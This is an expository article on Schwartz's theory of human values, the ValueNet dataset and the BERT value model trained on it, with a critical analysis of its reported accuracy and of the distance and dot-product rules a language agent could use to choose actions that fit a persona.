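# Value models learned from human value data, and their use in choosing what language agents say and do

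## Human values, value surveys and agents that act through text

A value model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text and the name of a human value, such as security or benevolence, and returns a number for how much the text serves or harms that value. Researchers train it on people's judgements about everyday situations. A language agent, a program that talks and acts by producing text, can use these numbers to choose between possible replies or actions. It compares the scores of each option with its own or a user's priorities and picks the one that fits best.

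In a text adventure game, players read descriptions and type what their characters do. If a king in such a game tells a servant to bring him a sceptre, the servant can obey, run away, or steal it. All three actions are good English and the game allows them, so which one is right depends on what the servant cares about. A servant who prizes duty will obey, one who craves independence may run away, and one who wants wealth above all has a reason to steal. The servant in *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is dutiful. The persona, a few lines of text that describe the character, implies a high priority on conformity and tradition and a lower one on self-direction and stimulation.

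Those four terms come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) calls his theory the most widely used value model in psychological research.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Norms and attitudes, by contrast, concern a particular act or object. Each person ranks values by importance, and these rankings are their value priorities. Nearly everyone thinks safety and pleasure are good, but people disagree about which should come first when they cannot have both. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, repeat Schwartz's examples of what counts as a value (security and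 independence) and what does not (thirst and a liking for blue ties).

Schwartz derives ten values from three needs that he considers universal: the needs of the body, of coordination between people, and of group survival. Conformity, for example, is a value because groups last only if their members hold back impulses that would hurt one another. The ten values form a circle. The table below lists them in order around it, so the values in the first and last rows are also neighbours.

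| Value | What a person who holds it wants | Higher-order group | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Universalism | The good of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Tolerance; concern; nature |
| Benevolence | The good of the people close to them | Self-transcendence | Dependability; caring |
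| Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Security | Safety and stability, for self and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of their society | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
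| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change | Stimulation |

Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, so one action can often serve both. Seeking success (achievement) tends to go well with seeking authority (power), and both tradition and conformity lead people to submit to outside expectations. Values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, and pursuing personal success can interfere with helping others. Two oppositions summarise the circle, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

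Most actions affect several values at once. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of going to church, which may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence for a person while working against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The servant faces a similar conflict, because running away serves self-direction but damages conformity, however the servant does it.

Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure from samples in 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers also added survey items for values they thought he might have missed, and these items fit within the existing ten values. The borders between the ten are more flexible. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as their work requires. Later research found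 that people reliably distinguish about 19 values, and the last column of the table is based on these. Two of the 19 fall on borders between the original values and have no row of their own: face (protecting one's public image), between power and security, and humility, between conservation and self-transcendence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the survey for the refined theory to 9,590 Chinese participants and found that it measured all 19 values consistently.

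### Measuring one person's priorities

The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" describes hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" describes conformity. The format avoids asking respondents to rate abstract words such as "equality", which would assume that they already have a worked-out view of their own values. The researcher averages the ratings for each value. The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits.

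Raw averages can mislead because some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones. Researchers therefore usually centre the answers by subtracting each person's mean rating over all items from that person's score for each value. Suppose Ana and Ben fill in a survey that covers four values with one portrait each.

| | Ana, raw | Ana, centred | Ben, raw | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
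| Security | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Achievement | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ana rates security higher than Ben does, 5 against 4, but the centred scores show that it is Ben's top priority and only a middling one for Ana. GESIS, the German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing people and for correlating values with other variables. The reason, as the church example suggests, is that when an action helps some values and hurts others, a person's choice should depend on the balance between them, which a single raw rating cannot show.

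Borg and Bardi (2016) point out in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that a person who rates every value low may care less about values as guides to life, and that centring removes this information. Centring also changes results. In a meta-analysis they discuss, the value of power correlated with the personality trait of agreeableness at −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with raw ones. A value profile made of centred ratings therefore shows an agent which values matter most to a person, but not how strongly the person holds any of them.

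The short survey is also imprecise for individuals. The 21-item version measures each value with two or three portraits, and Schwartz gives an average reliability of 0.57 for the ten values, on a scale where 1 means that the items for a value agree perfectly. The 57-item version reaches 0.77. Noise of that size has little effect on the average of a large national sample, but it matters a good deal for an agent that is supposed to act for one user.

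### How well values predict what people do

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with how often they did things that express those values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms explain the weaker relationships, because when everyone is under pressure to be polite or helpful, people who care little about conformity or benevolence behave much like those who care a lot.

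Later work has mostly confirmed that the link is modest. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) looked at studies that used general moral values to explain specific acts, and found that the significant correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3. Values therefore explained at best about 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour (the square of the correlation). Those studies used questionnaires about morality rather than the PVQ, but van den Berg and colleagues also describe the effects in research on Schwartz's values as weak to moderate. Even these figures may overstate the link, because people like to appear consistent. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values match self-reported behaviour better than they match actual behaviour or behaviour reported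 by others.

Part of the explanation is that several steps separate a value from an act. A person must notice that the value is at stake, weigh it against others, form an intention and carry it out, and circumstances can interfere at each step. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty. She may well refuse to issue a friend's permit without due procedure, but if the friend and a stranger are both drowning and she can save only one, nobody expects her to put fairness first and choose at random. Skimina and colleagues make a related distinction between value traits, which are a person's standing priorities, and value states, which are the values that matter to the person during a particular activity. The PVQ measures traits, whereas an agent choosing its next line of dialogue is in something more like a state.

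Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that a value is more strongly related to behaviour among people who consider it more important, so an average over everyone understates the relation for those people. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, followed between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults and saw the same pattern one and two years later, including in charitable donations. The kind of value also matters. Across 176,216 people in 78 countries, Joyal-Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, found that a focus on others was quite consistently associated with more prosocial and less antisocial behaviour. A focus on oneself tended to be associated with more of both, so a high score for achievement or power is poor grounds for predicting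 that someone will be unkind.

*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* recounts an earlier study that is the closest human experiment to the situation of an agent that acts through text. Participants read about hypothetical situations with two possible actions, each expressing a different value. Their values were related to their choices, but only through how attractive they found each option; with attractiveness held constant, values had no further effect. The agent lacks this judgement of attractiveness, and a value model in effect supplies it from values alone.

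Even a perfect measure of a person's values would leave most of the variation in their behavior unexplained, which limits how well the technique can predict what a particular person would do. This limit does not apply to an agent built to act on stated priorities. Such an agent can in principle be far more consistent than people are, though it would then be a less realistic imitation of a person.

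### Self-reports and annotations

Human value data includes self-reports, such as a completed PVQ, in which people describe their own priorities, and annotations, in which people judge how a sentence relates to a value, regardless of their own view of that value. To build ValueNet, the dataset behind the servant's value model, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked workers whether someone who holds a given value would do or say what a sentence describes, and coded "yes", "no" and "unrelated" as +1, −1 and 0. Kiesel and colleagues had three annotators read each of 5,270 arguments and mark which of 54 values lay behind it. For instance, an argument that austerity would cut a country's deficit received the labels "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible".

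An agent needs both sorts of information. Ben's profile puts security first but doesn't show whether running from the king is safe. An annotated sentence may link running away to danger, but the agent can't tell from it whether Ben minds danger.

Survey answers and annotators' labels also go wrong in different ways. *Assessment of Personal Values for Data-Driven Human Resource Management* (Kimura, 2023) reviews evidence that people bias their survey answers towards what others approve of. When acquaintances rate someone's values, their ratings have a median correlation of only 0.47 with the person's own. Annotators have less reason to flatter themselves because they are not describing their own values. They supply the conventional reading of an act, but not every act has one. Skimina and colleagues discuss behaviour that some people perform out of one value and others out of its opposite.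 The servant might obey out of respect for custom, fear of punishment or hope of promotion, and a single label for "obeys the king" under each value does not distinguish these motives.

Researchers also cannot reliably infer a person's priorities from their writing. Kimura describes a dictionary of value words built from blog posts, essays and social media updates. Its scores had good internal consistency but correlated only weakly to moderately with the writers' self-reports.

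### Scoring text and ranking candidates

To turn annotations into a value model, researchers start with a text encoder, a neural network that converts text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Google researchers released one such encoder, BERT, in 2018. It is small by present standards and was trained largely by predicting hidden words in large amounts of ordinary prose. Qiu and colleagues put a marker for the value in front of the sentence, feed both into BERT, and add a final layer that reduces the vector to one number between −1 and +1.

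Fitting that number to the labels is a regression. Suppose the annotators gave "I stole my master's silver" a −1 for conformity and the model returns −0.4. The error is 0.6, so the squared error is 0.36. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error over thousands of sentences. The trained model can then score new sentences because they resemble the labeled ones, though the resemblance may be only in keywords and tone rather than in meaning.

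In the system that Qiu and colleagues built for LIGHT, a fantasy text game, a first model rates every available reply or action (the candidates) for how well it suits the conversation and the setting. The value model then reorders the top three according to the character's priorities, a step known as re-ranking. It does not generate text and cannot choose a candidate outside those three, so a servant who values independence above everything will not run away if the first model ranks that action fourth.

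## The ValueNet dataset and the model trained on it

The servant's value model learned from ValueNet, a set of 21,374 sentences that Qiu and colleagues presented in 2022 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Each entry pairs a short sentence with one of the ten Schwartz values and a label, which is +1 if the sentence supports the value, −1 if it goes against it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The meaning of a value score depends on how people chose these labels.

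### Collecting the sentences and labels

ValueNet's sentences come from Social-Chem-101, a collection that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020 for studying everyday social norms. It contains ordinary situations and the rules of thumb people use to judge them. ValueNet reuses the situations, which average about twelve words. One of the shorter ones is "I miss mom." *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) reprints another situation, "Myles wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game," with a positive label for achievement.

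Most everyday sentences have no bearing on any particular value, so labelling a random sample would waste a lot of money. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) decided against random sampling on Reddit for this reason in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. Qiu and colleagues searched by keyword instead. They compiled a word list for each value, starting with the words in Schwartz's definition. They added similar and associated words from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and more from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. People checked the lists. The search ignored word endings, so one entry could match several forms of a word.

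Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the sentences in three rounds. Each worker saw the definition of one value throughout, along with solved examples of a "yes", a "no" and an "unrelated". After answering a trial question correctly, the worker went on to ten questions, two of which were hidden checks. To prepare the checks, two doctoral students labelled some of the sentences and kept 100 on which they agreed. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed.

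Four workers judged each sentence, and they agreed 64.9 per cent of the time. People who picked one of three answers at random would agree about a third of the time, so the raw percentage overstates their agreement. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was 0.48, which is normal for judgements about values. Two people who judged whether Reddit comments were for or against a value for Borenstein and colleagues reached 0.47 on a similar measure, and the annotators who labelled arguments for Kiesel and colleagues reached 0.49 on another.

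Qiu and colleagues then kept only the sentences on which at least three of the four workers agreed. This removes careless answers, but it also removes sentences that reasonable people read differently, in both the training and test data. An agent in a conversation has to judge such sentences too, so accuracy on ValueNet probably overstates how well the model would do in use.

Qiu and colleagues split the remaining sentences into 16,030 for training, 3,206 for validation and 2,138 for testing. They also released two variants of the dataset. The balanced version drops some of the sentences for benevolence, the largest group. The augmented version adds back sentences on which workers agreed less and labels them "unrelated". This label is questionable, because if two workers think a sentence serves a value and two think it harms the value, all four think the sentence is related to it.

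### What a label records

A ValueNet label is an agreed opinion about how a sentence bears on a value, so it doesn't measure the workers' own priorities. Inferring the writer's priorities from such labels is also risky. Borenstein and colleagues trained models on ValueNet and Kiesel and colleagues' arguments, applied them to Reddit communities for about thirty countries, and compared the results with those countries' survey scores. The correlations ranged from −0.31 for benevolence to 0.22 for tradition, which is close to no relation. Part of the mismatch must come from Reddit's users, who don't represent their countries' populations well. But a community can also talk about a value often because its members feel it is lacking.

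ValueNet's labels come only from workers who judged other people's situations. *Data and Code for Manuscript Predicting How Social Situations Affect Personal Values* (2022) covers 283 everyday situations and one value, enjoyment of life, with labels from both the people who described the situations and external annotators. Outside judgments are a reasonable basis for a game character whose conduct has to make sense to onlookers, but a weaker one for an assistant whose user may see the situation differently from most people.

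The annotation question is slightly ambiguous. Workers judged whether a person who holds the value would do or say what the sentence describes, but Qiu and colleagues also define the label as the scenario's effect on the value. These definitions agree for deliberate acts but can give different labels for misfortunes. For example, someone who cares a lot about pleasure might well say "I forgot how to be happy", although the situation clearly harms pleasure.

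Two other features of the dataset matter when an agent compares scores. The labels don't record degree, so snubbing a neighbour and burning down his house would both get −1 for benevolence. Most sentences also have a label for only one value. The paper reports 21,374 scenarios and the same number of samples, and each scenario was selected because it contained a keyword for some value. Running away from the king bears on conformity, security and self-direction, but a typical ValueNet entry would record only one of them.

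### How the model produces a score

BERT receives a start marker, the value marker and the sentence, and the final layer turns its output into a single number x. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, then squeezes x into the range from −1 to +1. The ordinary sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, so the version here is presumably a stretched one:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−x)) − 1

To score a sentence on all ten values, the program runs it through BERT ten times, changing only the value marker. Qiu and colleagues defined these markers for this task, so the model learns to use the power marker largely from the sentences that contain it, of which there are at most a few thousand.

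Training minimises the squared error, and this determines how to read a score. Suppose that among sentences the model can't tell apart, a share p₊ have the label +1, a share p₋ have −1, and the rest, p₀, have 0. If the model gives them all the score v, its average squared error is

p₊(1 − v)² + p₋(1 + v)² + p₀v²

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = p₊ − p₋, so the best score is the chance that workers would label the sentence positive minus the chance that they would label it negative. A score of 0.4 could mean a 40 per cent chance of +1 and a 60 per cent chance of "unrelated", or a 70 per cent chance of +1 and a 30 per cent chance of −1. It doesn't mean that the sentence serves the value mildly. A score of 0 is even more ambiguous, since it covers both a sentence that clearly has nothing to do with the value and one that is equally likely to help or harm it. The difference matters to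 an agent choosing an action, because only the second kind risks harming the value.

Other researchers have used the same labels in ways that avoid parts of this problem. Borenstein and colleagues split the task between two models. One estimates whether a text is relevant to a value, and the other, trained only on the +1 and −1 labels, estimates whether the text supports or opposes it. Kim and colleagues address the lack of degrees in the labels. They have large language models compare pairs of texts and pick the one that expresses the value more strongly, then fit a scale to the results of many comparisons, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

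### Accuracy

Qiu and colleagues tested BERT, two of its variants (DistilBERT and RoBERTa), and a larger model, BART. For comparison, they also trained fastText, a much simpler model that represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors. Basic fastText ignores word order, so it represents "the servant robbed the king" and "the king robbed the servant" identically. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa output a continuous score, which Qiu and colleagues rounded to the nearest label. They trained BART to predict one of the three labels directly.

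BERT got 61 per cent of the test sentences right and fastText 58 per cent. Whether 61 per cent is any good depends on how common each label is, and the published results are enough to work that out. They include each model's recall for each label, meaning the share of sentences with that label that the model got right. Accuracy is the average of the three recalls, weighted by how common the labels are. There are several models and only three unknown shares, which must add up to 1. Shares of about 50 per cent for −1, 30 per cent for 0 and 20 per cent for +1 fit nearly everything:

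| Model | Recall for −1 | Recall for 0 | Recall for +1 | Accuracy implied by the recalls | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| BART | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

For BERT, for example, 0.50 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.39 = 0.61. Work on the released data by a separate group, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), supports the estimate. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, they merged the +1 and −1 labels into a single label, "relevant", and their results imply that 32 per cent of their ValueNet test sentences were unrelated to the value. Their test set has a slightly different mix of sentences because it gives all ten values equal weight.

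About half the test sentences are negative, so a program that always answered −1 would score about 0.50. BERT scores 11 points higher than this baseline, and fastText scores 8 points higher.

BERT is also better at detecting harm than help, identifying 74 per cent of the sentences that harm a value but only 39 per cent of those that serve one. When it labels a sentence positive, it is right 71 per cent of the time, so positive scores are fairly reliable but rare. An agent using this model will often miss that an action serves something its character cares about.

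Rounding discards information that an agent would use, so squared error is arguably the fairer measure. BERT's was 0.39. With labels in the proportions above, the best constant answer is −0.3, which has a squared error of 0.61, so BERT accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the labels. Comparing BERT with FastText, whose squared error was 0.66, favors BERT because a program that answers in whole labels has a squared error of at least 1 for every mistake and 4 for confusing +1 with −1, while a regression model can give a score in between.

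### A mistake in the published results

The BART row in the table can't be right. Qiu and colleagues report that BART had the highest accuracy, 0.67, and attribute this to its training as a classifier, but they also report that it got no negative sentences right. Half the sentences are negative, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.50, and with the recalls in the table it would be 0.35. The reported squared error of 0.52 doesn't fit those recalls either. BART would be wrong on 65 per cent of the sentences, so its squared error would be at least 0.65 if it answers in whole labels.

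The most likely explanation is that the columns were shifted. Classifiers usually number their classes from zero, so −1, 0 and +1 would have become 0, 1 and 2. If someone then copied the results for classes 0 and 1 into the columns for labels 0 and +1, the −1 column would be empty and the results for class 2 would be lost. BART's recall would then be 0.83 for negative sentences and 0.49 for unrelated ones, and a recall of 0.54 for positive ones would produce exactly the reported 0.67. This is a reconstruction, but the numbers fit it well, and the same column is empty for all three versions of the dataset. If it is correct, BART really was the best of the models, and it found noticeably more of the positive sentences than BERT.

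Another oddity is that RoBERTa's eleven figures for the balanced dataset are identical to those for the original one. Training on different data would almost certainly have changed at least one of them in the second decimal place, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Neither mistake affects the BERT results, which are consistent with one another. But the 0.67 accuracy reported for ValueNet's best model is inconsistent with the recalls printed beside it, which is a problem for anyone who cites it.

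### Differences between values

The average accuracy is 0.61, but it varies widely between values. The table below gives BERT's accuracy for each value on the original dataset. The last column, from Borenstein and colleagues, shows how well two annotators agreed on whether Reddit comments were for or against each value. A score of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance.

| Value | BERT's accuracy on ValueNet | Agreement between two people on Reddit comments (kappa) |
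|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Benevolence | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Hedonism | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Tradition | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Achievement | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Security | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Universalism | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Self-direction | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| Power | 0.35 | 0.30 |

There are three possible labels, so the most common one must cover at least a third of the sentences for any value. A program that always gave that label would score at least 0.33 on power, and BERT's 0.35 is barely above that minimum. The high score for conformity also calls for some caution, because always answering −1 would do well if most of the conformity sentences describe people breaking rules. There are only about 200 test sentences per value on average, so the differences in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance, but the gap between conformity and power is far too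 wide for that.

The five values on which BERT does worst are also the five on which the two annotators agreed least. Each kappa is based on only 20 comments, so any single one is weak evidence, but the overlap suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the values themselves. It is usually clear whether an act breaks a rule, but whether it expresses independence or a wish for control often depends on motives that a single sentence leaves out.

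More data may also improve accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues removed some of the benevolence sentences to make the balanced version, accuracy on benevolence fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

The servant's scores are therefore of very uneven quality. The model is best at scoring conformity, which favours obeying the king, and poor at scoring self-direction, which favours running away. A servant who steals the sceptre for wealth would be relying on the power score, which is close to useless.

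### Signs that the model relies on surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as a keyword or a gloomy tone, that predicts the label without being the value itself. The keyword search makes it an obvious worry that the model relies on such cues. But every sentence labelled for security was found with a security keyword, including those that workers called unrelated, so a model that treated every keyword as a sign that the value is at stake would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

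The results of van der Meer and colleagues support this. They tested several methods of deciding whether a ValueNet sentence is relevant to a value. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of relevant sentences it finds with the share of sentences it marks as relevant that actually are. A dictionary of value words scored 0.45, barely above the 0.40 for calling every sentence relevant. Qiu and colleagues' model scored 0.59, and a BERT model that van der Meer and colleagues trained for this task scored 0.66, so both models pick up more than a list of value words.

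Because the search returned only sentences with keywords, the training set contains few plain sentences unrelated to the value in question, though these come up constantly when the model is used. For example, the model scores "I will fetch it at once, sire" ten times, for stimulation and universalism as well as for conformity, and the sentence contains nothing like a keyword for most of those values. The test set has the same gap, so the accuracy figures don't cover these cases.

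The lead over fastText is narrow. Three points on a test set of 2,138 is about 64 sentences, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly two points either way. FastText was more accurate than BERT on the balanced version (0.59 against 0.57) but less accurate on the augmented version (0.52 against 0.58). Qiu and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models are generally better than fastText, which is fair for the squared error but somewhat overstated for accuracy.

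fastText, which ignores word order, thus predicts ValueNet labels nearly as well as BERT, which doesn't. Word choice alone is therefore enough to predict most of the labels that either program gets right. BERT could still be using the meaning of the sentences, even where the words alone would be enough. Its positive answers are right 71 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for fastText, which suggests that it does pick up something extra. Finding out what that is would require sentences whose word choice suggests one label and whose meaning suggests another, and ValueNet wasn't built to supply them.

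Qiu and colleagues plotted the model's scores on the ten values for four sentences, using a radar chart for each. Three of the charts look sensible. The model links "I miss mom" to benevolence, forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed to power and conformity, and not wanting others to use one's property without permission to self-direction and security. The fourth sentence, "I forgot how to be happy", gets low scores for all ten values, though one would expect a strongly negative score for hedonism and something near zero for, say, tradition. Qiu and colleagues comment that the model predicts the overall polarity well but needs to get better at telling values apart.

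Given how the model was trained, it is unsurprising that it tends to score a sentence similarly on all ten values. If a sentence has a label for hedonism only, the training error is the same whether the model gives it −1 for hedonism alone or −1 for all ten values. The model has to learn from other sentences that the values differ, and because half of all labels are negative, a low score for a sentence that sounds bad is a good guess for any value. Such scores are much less useful for choosing actions, because if running away gets the same low score on every value, they give an independent servant no more reason to run than a dutiful one.

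The four examples show that a model can reach a respectable accuracy on ValueNet and still fail to tell values apart within a single sentence, which an agent with a value profile needs it to do. Four examples are too few to show how common this failure is, and the test set can't measure it directly because most of its sentences are paired with only one value.

### Limits and merits of the design

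Qiu and colleagues name two limits of ValueNet. The workers judged single sentences without context, and the dataset reflects English-speaking culture in North America. They expect agreement to hold across cultures for some scenarios and to vary dramatically for others. Context matters even within one culture, since refusing a direct order means something different in a family kitchen than on a battlefield. ValueNet's scenarios also come mostly from modern daily life, so the servant's model has to apply what it learned about conformity from examples like bedtimes and baseball to a fantasy kingdom with kings and sceptres.

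The design still has considerable advantages. Because the labels record how acts bear on values and not what anyone prefers, one model can serve any number of characters or users. Changing the servant from dutiful to rebellious means changing ten numbers in his profile, with no new training. A dataset of which actions people liked best would mix preferences with the acts' bearing on values, and new data would have to be collected for every new character. The "unrelated" label is also useful, because a model trained only on help and harm would have to classify every sentence as one or the other. Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to train dialogue systems, which a list of preferred actions would hardly have allowed.

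Later tests have also supported the labels more than the model. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems on the augmented version of ValueNet. BERT scored 0.61, while GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model from 2024, scored 0.72 when asked about all the values at once and 0.78 when asked about them one at a time. Their task was to decide whether a value is relevant, so these figures may not be comparable with those of Qiu and colleagues. But BERT and GPT-4o-mini were tested on the same data, and GPT-4o-mini had not been fine-tuned on it, so it would not have scored so much higher if the labels were mostly noise.

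Kim and colleagues found something similar with a panel of language models. The models' direct ratings matched the sign of the ValueNet label 82.5 per cent of the time, and a scale built from pairwise comparisons matched it 86.8 per cent of the time. The scale also put 84.2 per cent of sentence pairs in the same order as the human labels, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. An agent needs this kind of ordering to choose among several candidates. However, in the direct ratings, the models disagreed with one another about whether the text served or harmed the value for 48 per cent of the items. With pairwise comparisons, this fell to 29 per cent. Newer models recover ValueNet's labels far better than BERT did, but an agent's choice can still depend on which newer model scores the candidates.

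## From value scores to a choice: the selection rule and its alternatives

A value model gives an agent ten numbers for each candidate. To choose between candidates, the agent also needs ten numbers for the character or user it acts for, and a formula for comparing the two lists. Different formulas can lead to different choices from the same scores, so an agent may act out of character even when its value model is accurate.

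### The distance rule

Qiu and colleagues get the servant's numbers by running his persona through the same value model that scores the candidates. If f_v(p) is the persona's score for value v and f_v(a) is the candidate's, the rule is

u(a) = √( Σ_v (f_v(p) − f_v(a))² )

with the sum running over the ten values. This is the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, between two points in a space with one dimension per value.

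The paper calls u(a) the utility of the candidate and has the agent maximise it. Maximising u(a) would make the agent pick the candidate least like its persona, so the rule makes sense only if the agent minimises it. The program presumably did minimise it, since re-ranking slightly improved its predictions in the game.

Here is an example with invented scores and only two values. The servant's persona scores 0.6 for conformity and −0.4 for stimulation.

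| Candidate | Conformity | Stimulation | Distance from persona | Dot product with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fetch the sceptre | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| B: run away | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1.63 | −0.64 |
| C: kneel and vow never to leave the king's side | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

A differs from the persona by 0.1 on each value, so its distance is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. This is the smallest of the three distances, so the agent chooses A. An agent that maximised the distance would run away instead.

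The last column uses the dot product, another common way to compare two lists of numbers. It multiplies the persona's score for each value by the candidate's score and adds up the results. For A, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.42. The candidate with the highest dot product is chosen, which here is C.

A little algebra shows why the two rules disagree. Squaring the distances doesn't change their order, and

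|p − a|² = |p|² − 2 p·a + |a|²

where p·a is the dot product and |a|² is the sum of the candidate's squared scores. The term |p|² is the same for every candidate, so the nearest candidate is the one with the highest value of p·a − ½|a|². In other words, the distance rule is the dot product minus a penalty for strong scores in either direction. The penalty is 0.17 for A and 0.82 for C, which more than cancels C's lead of 0.50.

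The distance rule's choice also depends on how strong the persona's scores are. If the servant's two scores were a third stronger (0.8 and −0.53), C would be nearer than A, and he would make the vow even though the ratio between his priorities had not changed. Under the dot product, strengthening all the persona's scores by the same factor never changes the choice.

### Matching a character or serving a goal

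The distance rule is an ideal-point model. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* traces the idea to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who assumed that each person has a favourite position on a scale and ranks options by how close they are to it. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) explains that in recommendation systems, the ideal point is the combination of features a user would like most. The model suits features that a person can have too much of, such as sweetness in tea.

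The dot product treats each value as a goal, so a candidate that serves an important value more always scores higher, other things being equal. It is the limit of an ideal-point model as the ideal point moves infinitely far away in the direction of the persona's priorities.

Research on how well people fit their jobs bears on which of these readings of "priority" is better. In *Complementary and Supplementary Fit*, Cable and Edwards separate how much of something a person wants from how important it is to that person. An employee might consider autonomy very important and still want only a moderate amount of it. Cable and Edwards surveyed 963 employees of four water treatment agencies, with questions based on Schwartz's circle. Getting the desired amount and sharing the employer's view of what is important each predicted employees' attitudes to their work when the other was held constant,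 so one can't replace the other.

Schwartz's priorities measure importance. An agent can use them to decide how much weight to give a value, but they don't set a target amount, which the distance rule needs. The definitions in Qiu and colleagues' own paper also fit the distance rule poorly. By those definitions, a candidate that is preferable to another in terms of security has a higher security score. Under the distance rule, however, a higher score improves a candidate only until it reaches the persona's own score, and makes it worse after that.

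There is still a reasonable case for matching. ValueNet's workers judged what someone who holds a value would do or say, so a candidate's scores partly describe the kind of person who would act that way. The candidate nearest the servant's profile is then the one most typical of people like the servant. That is close to what the LIGHT task requires, since the program has to predict what a human player did in the role, and human players probably don't make a dutiful servant as dutiful as possible at every turn. But a user who puts security first wants an assistant to choose the safer of two otherwise equal options, even if the other option's security score is closer to the user's profile.

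ValueNet's scores don't support the matching argument well, because they reflect how likely workers are to choose a label, not how strongly an act serves a value. C's conformity score of 1.0 would mean that nearly every worker would say it serves conformity, and A's score of 0.5 would mean that many would not. With such scores, the distance rule picks A because people would be less sure that it is dutiful at all, whereas it is supposed to pick A for being moderately dutiful.

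The dot product rewards extremes. If one candidate's scores are exactly twice another's and both suit the persona, the dot product always picks the stronger one. Scoring all ten values reduces this problem. The vow in C would take away the servant's freedom and much of his pleasure, which should lower its scores for self-direction and hedonism, and therefore its total, provided that the persona gives these values at least some positive weight. Much of what looks like too much conformity is harm to other values. Where scoring all ten values isn't enough, a designer can build in diminishing returns, for example by letting a rise from 0 to 0.5 count for more than a rise from 0.5 to 1.

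### Scoring a person and an act with one model

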